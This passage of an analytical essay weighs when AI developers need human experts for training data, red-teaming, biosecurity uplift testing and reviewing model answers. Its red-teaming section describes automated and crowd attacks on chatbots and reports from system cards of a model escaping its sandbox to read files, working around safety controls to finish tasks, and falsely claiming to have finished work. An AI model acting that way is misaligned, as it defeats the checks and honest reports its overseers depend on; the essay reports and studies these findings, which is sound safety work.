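Machine-made tasks can also improve a model. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a program that generates command-line tasks without human annotators or answers from a stronger model. Training on these tasks consistently improved models of several sizes, including on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-curated benchmark. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports that training in fully synthetic environments improved models across the Terminal-Bench tests and on SWE-bench. An improvement after training on expert-written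 tasks therefore doesn't show that the tasks had to come from experts.

These results also don't show that machine-made tasks are as good as expert-written ones. The teams trained different models, so their gains aren't directly comparable with Surge AI's. *Tmax* (2026), another recipe based on synthetic tasks, cites earlier work in which dataset quality made a significant difference. The pipeline in *Endless Terminals* also kept only tasks that OpenAI's o3 could solve, which removed faulty tasks but also good ones that were too hard for o3. An expert can write a task that no current model can solve, and such tasks are most valuable to a developer whose model is already among the best.

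The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Scale AI, another seller of human data. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same requests, one using criteria written by people and the other using criteria written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran the comparison on 1,500 everyday requests, then on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics.

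| Training requests | Test | Before training | o3-mini's criteria | People's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Held-out requests | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Everyday | AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Everyday | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Everyday | Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Science | Held-out problems | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Science | GPQA | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
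| Science | GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human criteria did better on seven of nine measures (the table omits two that used the same held-out requests). But the criteria used to grade the held-out sets came from the same human writing process, which gave the human version an advantage. The large lead on AlpacaEval disappeared after an adjustment for length, so it may have come mostly from longer answers. The differences on the other public tests were under one point.

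On the held-out sets, people's advantage was 2.1 points for science and 2.2 for everyday requests. It should have been larger in science if specialist knowledge were the main thing they added, but the two scores measure different things, so this is only weak evidence. Rezaei and colleagues gained about as much again by having o3-mini compare pairs of answers during training and add new criteria to the human ones, which raised the best held-out scores to 63.2 and 41.5.

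No crowd workers or trained generalists wrote criteria for the science problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts had to write them. Current models are also far stronger than o3-mini and might close the gap.

### An experiment that would settle it

Surge AI could run a useful version of the missing experiment with data it already has. It would take the 1,000 ComplexConstraints requests, remove the criteria, and have four groups write new ones:

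- domain experts
- trained generalists with search engines and a language model
- crowd workers with the same tools
- a current language model working alone

Every group would get the same budget for each request, say $200. An expert charging $100 an hour could spend two hours on a request, while a generalist charging $25 could spend eight, or four generalists could each write a draft and compare them. Paying everyone for two hours instead would compare their skill, but a buyer wants to know what else the same money could buy. The model would need only a small part of its $200, so the researchers could report its results with a few dollars and with the full amount.

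The researchers would train the same starting model separately on each set of criteria, with identical settings, and repeat each run several times. People outside all four groups would write the test. It should include both criteria and blind judgements by practitioners, because a model's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse.

The test would also have to be large. Rezaei and colleagues found a gap of about two points between people and o3-mini. Surge AI measured Nemotron's gain on AdvancedIF, which has more than 1,600 requests, and the margin of error was about two points either way. A test of that size could barely detect a two-point gap. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests, or about 6,600. A benchmark with 100 tasks, such as GDP.pdf, could detect only a much larger difference.

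A second version should also let each group write the requests. Part of an expert's value may be knowing which problems come up at work, and giving everyone the same requests removes that advantage. It should also test several budgets, because the ranking can depend on how much a developer spends. For $1,000, Banerjee and colleagues could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. After training on 230 human examples, one of their models saw its win rate at summarising fall from 41% to 20%, and it needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover. A trial with only the smaller budget would have suggested that human data was harmful.

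Their results also suggest testing more than one source within each group. One of their human datasets, with preferences inferred from Reddit votes, left all three models worse than before training. Another, in which annotators followed written guidelines, brought steady improvement as the budget grew. Datasets that two firms sell as "expert" could differ just as much.

### Is human data more expensive than computing?

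The best-known estimate of what such data costs comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Their main example is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose developer reported spending about $500,000 on computing for reinforcement learning with roughly 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each example, which would bring the cost of the data to $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing.

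The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed price. The two costs are equal at about $3.57 per example, and published prices fall on both sides of that figure.

| Kind of work | Price per example | Cost of 140,000 | Compared with $500,000 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a trained Skywork annotator | $0.10 to $0.70 | $14,000 to $98,000 | 3% to 20% |
| Comparison by a crowd worker, in Banerjee's estimate | $1.30 | $182,000 | 36% |
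| Zhu and Kang's assumption | $100 | $14 million | 28 times |
| Ten to 20 hours of professional work at $50 an hour | $500 to $1,000 | $70 million to $140 million | 140 to 280 times |

The last row uses the time professionals spent on each ProfBench task, with a modest hourly rate chosen for illustration. Each row describes a different product. A Skywork annotator only chose between two existing answers, while a ProfBench author wrote a whole task and its criteria. Zhu and Kang's $100 is a reasonable guess for something in between, such as an original problem with a checked solution, but it would be far too much for a comparison and far too little for a long professional task.

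Zhu and Kang's $14 million is also an estimate of what the examples would have cost if people had produced them, not a record of what MiniMax paid. They say that MiniMax did not give its labelling costs, and that the $100 applies only to examples from people, not those distilled from another model. A developer can get mathematics problems with known answers from public collections for almost nothing, and can generate logic puzzles with a program. The estimate would be too high for any examples from such sources.

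Zhu and Kang point out that even a tenth of their price would make the data nearly three times as expensive as the computing. This is correct, but their price is 140 to 1,000 times the Skywork prices. Their other example is stronger. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, so the data would cost more than the computing at any price above 60 cents per example. However, that project adapted an existing model to one narrow task, which is very different from training a frontier model.

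The estimate also counts only the computing for the final training run and leaves out what developers spend on failed runs, small experiments and tests of new methods. In the MiniMax example, including that spending would change the conclusion only if the final run accounted for less than about 4% of the model's total computing cost. If the earlier work cost ten times as much as the final run, the total would be $5.5 million, still well below $14 million.

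The omission matters more for Zhu and Kang's estimate of the whole market. They add up the 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies and get 3.1 times the computing cost of the leading models released that year. The ratio would reverse if final training runs made up less than about a third of total computing costs. The revenue figure also includes data for experiments, tests and unreleased models, and perhaps work for customers who don't train language models, while the computing figure includes only the final runs of a few successful models. On the other hand, the revenue figure leaves out what developers spend on their own staff, who write instructions and check what the vendors deliver.

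Their growth figure deserves even less weight. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of this to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million. But an extra $99 million can't explain most of an 88-fold rise in a market where one company, Scale AI, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would count a tiny, fast-growing company as much as a large one.

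### A growing market

The market is large even if these estimates are too high. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025. Mercor's $20 billion valuation and the $400 an hour advertised to attorneys also suggest strong demand.

None of these figures directly measures what experts earn. Scale AI's $2 billion was a revenue forecast, and revenue includes a company's other costs and its profit as well as what it pays workers. Mercor's valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn. An advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to income unless the recruiter also guarantees the hours, because an attorney who works 10 hours at $400 an hour earns less than one who works 100 hours at $60.

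High pay reflects how scarce experts' time is, not how much their data improves a model. A recruiter has to offer a lawyer enough to compete with legal work, whether the lawyer's criteria raise a model's score by ten points or by none. To learn what the expertise is worth, a developer would have to compare the lawyer's criteria with a paralegal's.

### Does the spending show that experts are necessary?

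By one argument, years of rising payments to experts are good evidence that they provide something AI developers can't get elsewhere. Developers have strong reasons to spend carefully and can run experiments that outsiders never see. If cheaper data worked as well, a developer that noticed would switch to save money, and its competitors would follow.

The argument does count against the idea that expert data is useless. Surge AI's results also count against it, since a buyer who saw gains that large on its own tests would have good reason to order more. But a purchase can make sense even when a cheaper substitute would probably have worked. Suppose a batch of expert data costs $5 million, and a developer estimates a 10% chance that it will bring an improvement worth $100 million that cheaper data would miss. The expected benefit is $10 million, so buying is sensible even though the cheaper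 data would do just as well nine times out of ten.

Competition can have a similar effect. A developer that stops buying expert data saves only money and risks falling behind. If developers see each other buying, they may all continue without any of them testing the alternative. Buying may also be faster than building a synthetic data pipeline, and because competitors release new models so often, saving a few months can matter more than saving a few million dollars.

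The totals also combine spending on training data with spending on tests. A developer might train entirely on machine-made data and still pay physicians to check the resulting model. Even the spending on training data may reflect needs that most developers don't have, since only a company with the strongest model has no better one to copy.

A buyer's choice of data is much better evidence of that data's value when the buyer publishes the comparison behind the choice, as Meta did when it moved its Llama 2 annotators from writing demonstrations to choosing between model responses. A laboratory could provide the same kind of evidence about experts by giving half of a data order to generalists and reporting the results.

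## Does red-teaming still need human experts?

Machines can now write most of the test conversations for red-teaming, and for familiar harms such as insults they can also judge the replies. Developers still need experts to decide which dangers matter most, and to judge answers in biology and chemistry, where few people can tell a workable answer from a wrong one. To estimate what an ordinary person could do with a dangerous answer, developers need to run a trial with ordinary people, because experts' guesses can be badly wrong.

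### Choosing which harms to look for

OpenAI starts a round of red-teaming by asking who might be harmed, how, and by whom. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's staff draft a list of areas to test, and outside experts then refine or extend it. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI chooses people based on the list, and may consider their languages, age and country as well as their profession.

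OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions to discover new risks and specific scenarios to test known ones. Each expert usually records the prompt, the model's reply, the kind of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Open-ended work can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. For example, red-teamers talking to GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, and OpenAI then built tests for this.

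Crowd workers can also cover many topics. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked crowd workers to make Anthropic's models behave badly and left the choice of topic mostly to them. The workers tried topics including hate speech, animal abuse and subtle misinformation. But none of them asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included a lot of Python. The researchers thought someone might have tried it if more domain experts had taken part.

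A current language model could easily list harmful code among the things to test, so a developer may no longer need an expert to write the list. Deciding how much each item matters is harder, because it depends on what stops people from causing that harm today. A biosecurity specialist may know that the answer to a frightening question is in any textbook, while a dull question concerns the step where most attempts fail. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for which biosecurity experts chose pathogens based on their potential use as weapons. As with preference comparisons, a representative crowd rather than specialists should decide how offensive a joke must be to count as harmful.

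### Producing the test conversations

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At each turn of a conversation, the model gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a bad reply and produced preference comparisons for training a reward model. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

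The crowd workers made 38,961 attempts. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so total pay was probably between $60,000 and $75,000. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Paying by the conversation rewarded speed, and some workers reused one template, changing a word or two each time. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that did not appear in the crowd's data.

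Earlier that year, Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had automated the whole process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used one copy of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to write questions and another to answer them as a chatbot. A smaller model then classified each reply as offensive or not. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

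The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer to provoke offensive replies. The most successful version did so over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point, the model wrote questions that were about as varied and difficult as those from paid human adversaries.

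People and machines also found different failures. About 36% of the human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first half-million machine-written questions and at most 19% of those written after reinforcement learning. People tended to provoke the chatbot, while the machine found many harmless questions that the chatbot answered badly. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

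Developers have since combined human and automated red-teaming. For DALL-E 3, Ahmad and colleagues explain, OpenAI took prompts written by human red-teamers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. OpenAI still works in a similar way. Its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes internal and external testers looking for ways around the model's safeguards, repeated checks against weaknesses found earlier, and new rounds of attacks by OpenAI's automated attackers. Some of the hardest requests OpenAI used to compare the model with its predecessor came from human red-teamers, and others came from real use.

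A person may be needed to find a new kind of attack, but a machine can then generate many more examples of it and test every later model against them.

### The case for automated auditing

Automated audits test a model over many turns, not just with single questions. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, one model simulates the user and any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in 2025 and reports the results of its own audits when it releases a model.

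Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how an audit can compare models in detail. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted users who need help with subjects such as biology. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and more readily believed users who said they had permission. But it was less likely than earlier models to say falsely that it had finished a task. A panel of people would struggle to make these comparisons for every release, because they would have to repeat the same conversations with several models and grade them all by the same standard.

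Other methods also found problems. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated this as low severity. The company also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls to finish a task. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would have less than a 10% chance of containing any such case, although an audit can make finding one more likely by setting up situations that tend to trigger the behavior.

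An audit can also make a company too confident. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. By September the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

This is a good reason not to rely on audits alone, but a weaker argument for using experts, because monitoring caught the workarounds during ordinary use, without a specialist trying to provoke them. For general misbehaviour, more monitoring might be a better use of money than more red-teamers.

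### Judging whether a reply is dangerous

Even for everyday harms, people often disagree about whether an attack has worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale the original worker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the worker was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the rating from the original worker, who may have rated their own attack generously.

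A classifier is at least consistent, but it also misses some harms. Perez and colleagues used one trained on conversations between chatbots and paid adversaries, and any harm it failed to recognise was missing from the 18,444 replies it flagged.

Some crowd workers asked the model how to make a bomb or an illegal drug, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether the workers could evaluate the replies. A non-expert may mark confident nonsense as dangerous, or pass a dangerous reply because it reads like an ordinary technical discussion.

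Cybersecurity is technical too, but a tester can run an attack on a spare computer and see whether it works. Experts are still valuable for finding new weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, worked with a US government team that combined knowledge of cybersecurity and AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Once a team has found a vulnerability, a program can usually confirm it.

Biology and chemistry are the strongest case for expert red-teamers. Nobody can safely check instructions for a biological weapon by following them, and testing even a harmless stand-in may take weeks of laboratory work, so an expert judges the instructions instead.

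One of Anthropic's automated tests shows how hard it is to do without expert opinions. A model designs DNA fragments, and a program scores whether they would pass the screening that DNA manufacturers use and still work as intended. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't.

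Experts can also disagree. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Each expert used their own scenario and had their own conversations with the model, so they may have seen very different answers. With so few experts, the result can depend more on who does the testing than on which model they test.

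### What the virology test shows

The Virology Capabilities Test, first published in 2025, gives some reason to doubt the argument for experts. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while virologists averaged only about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

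Virologists get nearly four out of five such questions wrong in their own specialities, so a single virologist's verdict on a model's answer to a question this hard probably deserves little trust. But judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, particularly when the expert can ask the model for its reasons. The test itself could not exist without experts, who wrote and checked the questions together and supplied the answer key.

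The scores are also weak evidence of what anyone could achieve in a laboratory. Suppose a project depends on five such questions and fails if any answer is wrong. If mistakes are independent, someone following Mythos 5.1 would succeed about 7% of the time. By the same calculation, an average virologist would succeed about once in 1,900 attempts. Virologists plainly do better than that at work. The calculation leaves out that they can try again after a failure and ask colleagues for help.

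High scores on such tests are now common. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology abilities well above the human expert baselines. Outside testers found the model less capable than a human professional in cybersecurity, where they could have it attempt a whole attack. Tests made of separate questions can make a model look more dangerous than it would be over an entire project.

### What experts found that automated tests did not

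Anthropic ran both kinds of test on Mythos 5.1. In most of the human-run tests, participants used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Test | How Anthropic obtained the score | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer key | 58%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Two long virology tasks | Automatic grading | 0.81 and 0.87, both above the warning level of 0.80 |
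| DNA screening | Automatic grading | All criteria met for one of ten pathogens |
| Biology red-teaming | Experts' ratings | Median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness |
| Chemistry red-teaming | Experts' ratings | Comparable to a specialist for two experts, 0 for a third |

The experts judged the model less favorably than the first two tests, which alone make it look better than a virologist. They found it strong at reviewing the literature and planning, but it made scaling errors of tenfold or more, and some of its figures for doses and yields turned out to be guesses. It also told users that real obstacles were not a problem, then changed its answer when they objected. Its ideas were rarely new, and it tended to propose the same design however people phrased the request.

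These findings affected Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. The company treats the model as possibly able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but concluded that it could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one, because its ideas were weak, its judgement was poor and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion and chose the panel, but a multiple-choice score could not have revealed most of these faults. The automated tests covered more of virology than a few specialists could, and Anthropic can repeat them on every model under the same conditions.

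The judgement is also getting harder to make. Anthropic wrote that a similar conclusion about biology was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. Ahmad and colleagues had warned in 2024 that as models improved, people would need to know more and more to judge their outputs.

OpenAI has also tested a model on specialists' unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test built on 21 experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The results provide the answers, so the academics don't have to judge the model's reasoning. The model can't have memorised the results, because they were unpublished. However, the number of results is small, and the test will lose much of its value once the academics publish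 them.

Google also uses outside testers. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate".

A statement that experts found no serious problem means little unless readers know how many experts took part and how long they had. Ten experts with an afternoon each may miss a problem that one expert would find in a month. Anthropic gives these figures for one exercise, in which five biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports, notes that pre-release testing is sometimes done under severe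 time pressure.

### Estimating what a real person could do

A dangerous answer does little harm if nobody can act on it, so developers also try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model.

Anthropic's five biologists all had doctorates, and each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had to plan a way of making crops resistant to an engineered plant disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant diseases, and the other three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can make up for much of the difference between one trained biologist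 and another.

People with less relevant experience seem to gain less. When experts guided Mythos 5.1 through harmful scenarios, they rated most of the resulting plans largely feasible, though some of that feasibility presumably came from the experts. When Anthropic's science fellows attempted something similar, their plans were only marginally feasible, and even they had to draw on their training to ask useful questions. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

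An expert red-teamer can't show what a beginner would achieve, because the expert corrects mistakes without thinking about it and knows what to ask next. A language model may not be able to play the beginner either, since it would have to work without using knowledge it was trained on, and it can't make physical mistakes such as contaminating a sample.

### A trial with 153 novices

The laboratory trial mentioned earlier (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) is the largest public attempt to measure this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks.

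The participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. The trial centered on growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus common in research. Assessors used laboratory measurements to determine whether each attempt had succeeded, without knowing which group a sample came from.

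| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. One more success in the group with language models would have made the rates almost equal. The models helped most with growing cells, where that group also succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also got further through the other tasks, though they seldom finished them. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

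The effect was small partly because beginners couldn't spot wrong answers. When participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with language models ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), so these can't explain the small effect, although the models' training may still have led them to refuse some requests. Low benchmark scores can't explain it either, since the researchers chose these models partly for their results on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

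The trial doesn't show that the models were useless to beginners. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The models date from mid-2025 and are far behind current ones. Participants also had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture.

The trial also tested how well experts can predict beginners' performance. Before it began, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks, and 12% of the group without. Both estimates were too high, and the large benefit they expected from the models did not appear. The researchers had thought that growing cells would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of each group managed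 it. Experts had to design the tasks, but testing beginners was the only way to find out which ones they find difficult.

Such trials are too slow to run on every model. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during this eight-week trial. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, but the company says it may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier. Developers can also act without waiting for a trial. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help people cause such harm.

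## What happens when the reviewer is no better than the model?

As models improve, the people who check them need to know more, and eventually a reviewer may be wrong as often as the model is. A developer can already get a model's verdict on an answer cheaply. Paying for a person's verdict as well improves the training data only where the person is right and the model is wrong. The extra label changes nothing if the two agree, and it makes the data worse if they differ and the person is wrong.

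A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to their usefulness. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time adds nothing to a model that fails on the same 10% of questions, while one who is right only 60% of the time can still help if they catch some of the model's errors and the developer can tell which ones.

### What people would correct and what they would spoil

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Others were about different cultures, or about which of two replies a person had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $15 for a session of about an hour. Three people answered each question without help, and their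 most common answer counted as the panel's. Other panels of three answered the same questions with a model's help.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the unaided panels on 62.5%, but they often failed on different ones. The table also covers panels that saw three answers suggested by Sonnet. (Some of its figures follow by arithmetic from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report.)

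| Outcome | Panel without help | Panel with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and model both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the panel right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, the share of questions on which switching from the model's answer to the panel's would correct an error. The 15.5% is the risk, the share on which switching would spoil a correct answer. For any rule about when to switch,

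accuracy = model's accuracy + share corrected − share spoiled

Switching to the panel's answer every time gives 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%, the panel's own accuracy. A perfect chooser would switch only when it helped and reach 78.0%.

That figure is probably generous. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so there were more model errors to correct than there would be in much ordinary work. Some of the 12.7% is probably also luck. On a question with two possible answers, a coin toss would be right on half of the model's errors, and no one can tell beforehand which guesses will be right.

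Panels of people correctly answered more of the questions a model got wrong than a second model did. Someone who always picked the right answer when either member of a pair gave it would score 78.1% to 79.1% on the test questions by pairing a panel with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini, but only 74.9% by pairing the two models. Lucky guesses would account for part of the panels' advantage.

### Why help from a model made people less useful

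The panels with suggested answers saw Sonnet's three best candidates in random order, each with a short explanation. The researchers hid the model's ranking and confidence so that people would not just follow its first choice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. The panels agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, but on the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Even a perfect chooser would now reach only about 72% accuracy.

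Having the right answer on the screen did not help reviewers much. In one dataset about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

The other kind of help divided each task into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. This raised the panels' overall accuracy to 64.5%, but their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a drop that a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss.

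The size of these falls is uncertain for two reasons. Shi and colleagues collected the aided and unaided answers in separate rounds without randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed. The models that helped people also had no web search, while the versions used for comparison could search on two datasets that make up 39% of the questions, so some raters may have followed advice that was worse than the model's benchmark answer. The difference in search can't explain the whole effect, because people also became less likely to recognise dangerous plans, where that difference didn't apply. Unaided panels recognised 89.7% of the detailed dangerous plans, compared with 81.2% when they saw suggested answers and 84.9% when Gemini had divided the task.

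A developer could instead have people answer without the model's help and use a router, a program that chooses between the human's and the model's answer to each question. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–model pairings. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

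The routers mostly relied on confidence, which only weakly indicated who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for agreement within a panel is 64%, and chance would give 50%. A router also has to avoid replacing correct answers with wrong ones. If it switched to people's answers on half of the questions where they would correct the model and half of those where they would introduce an error, accuracy would fall by 1.4 points.

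### Would experts have done better?

Shi and colleagues drew the raters from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks and did not select them for subject knowledge. Specialists would probably catch more errors in their own field, so the 12.7% is a poor estimate of how much a panel of cardiologists would add to a model's judgements about heart disease. For some questions, it isn't clear who the specialists would be. Someone who grew up in a country may know its customs better than a professor of anthropology, and no profession trains people to tell when a language model is lying.

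The effect of showing people a model's answer seems more likely to carry over to experts. In the study of research reports described earlier, computer scientists who knew a subject fairly well often adopted a model judge's verdict after reading its reasons, while those with deep knowledge did so less often. Expertise may therefore weaken the effect without removing it. The failure of routing is weaker evidence about experts, since a specialist's confidence might be a better sign of accuracy than a crowd worker's.

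The percentages also depend on the answer key. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's reference answers to be right. If one in ten were wrong, those errors could account for a substantial part of the 34.7% of questions Sonnet appeared to fail, and some of the panels' corrections would be mistakes. This problem grows as models improve, because they make fewer real errors while the errors in the key remain.

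### Diagnosis, where the answer was already known

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results, also published in *Science*, for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system correctly diagnosed 83%. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and web search and 22% without them, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("'Better than doctors': Microsoft unveils its diagnostic tool MAI-DxO"). On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

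This is strong evidence that the system can outperform a generalist on such cases, but not that it outperforms specialists. 박, citing the news site TechCrunch, notes that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while a hospital would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) had criticised an earlier version of the study for testing only 21 generalists and denying them textbooks and colleagues. In the new version, access to references helped the physicians but closed less than a quarter of the gap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

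In the earlier version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the correct answer was the diagnosis published with each case, not one decided by the physicians who took the test. The treating doctors had usually had time, test results and specialist colleagues to help them reach that diagnosis.

A model then compared each proposed diagnosis with the published one, using a five-point scale that physicians had written. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, because a diagnosis that close would leave the patient's treatment largely the same. To check the model's grading, physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from people. They disagreed with the model's pass-or-fail grade on only five of the 112, and in four of those they would have passed a diagnosis that the model failed.

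The checkers therefore didn't need to be better diagnosticians than the system. A physician who would never have thought of a rare infection can still recognise that two phrases describe the same infection. The same approach could supply training rewards wherever old cases have reliable outcomes. It can't help with a new patient whose diagnosis nobody has confirmed. In that situation, a reviewer with 36% accuracy would have little basis for overruling the system.

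### Physics, where the answer key was wrong

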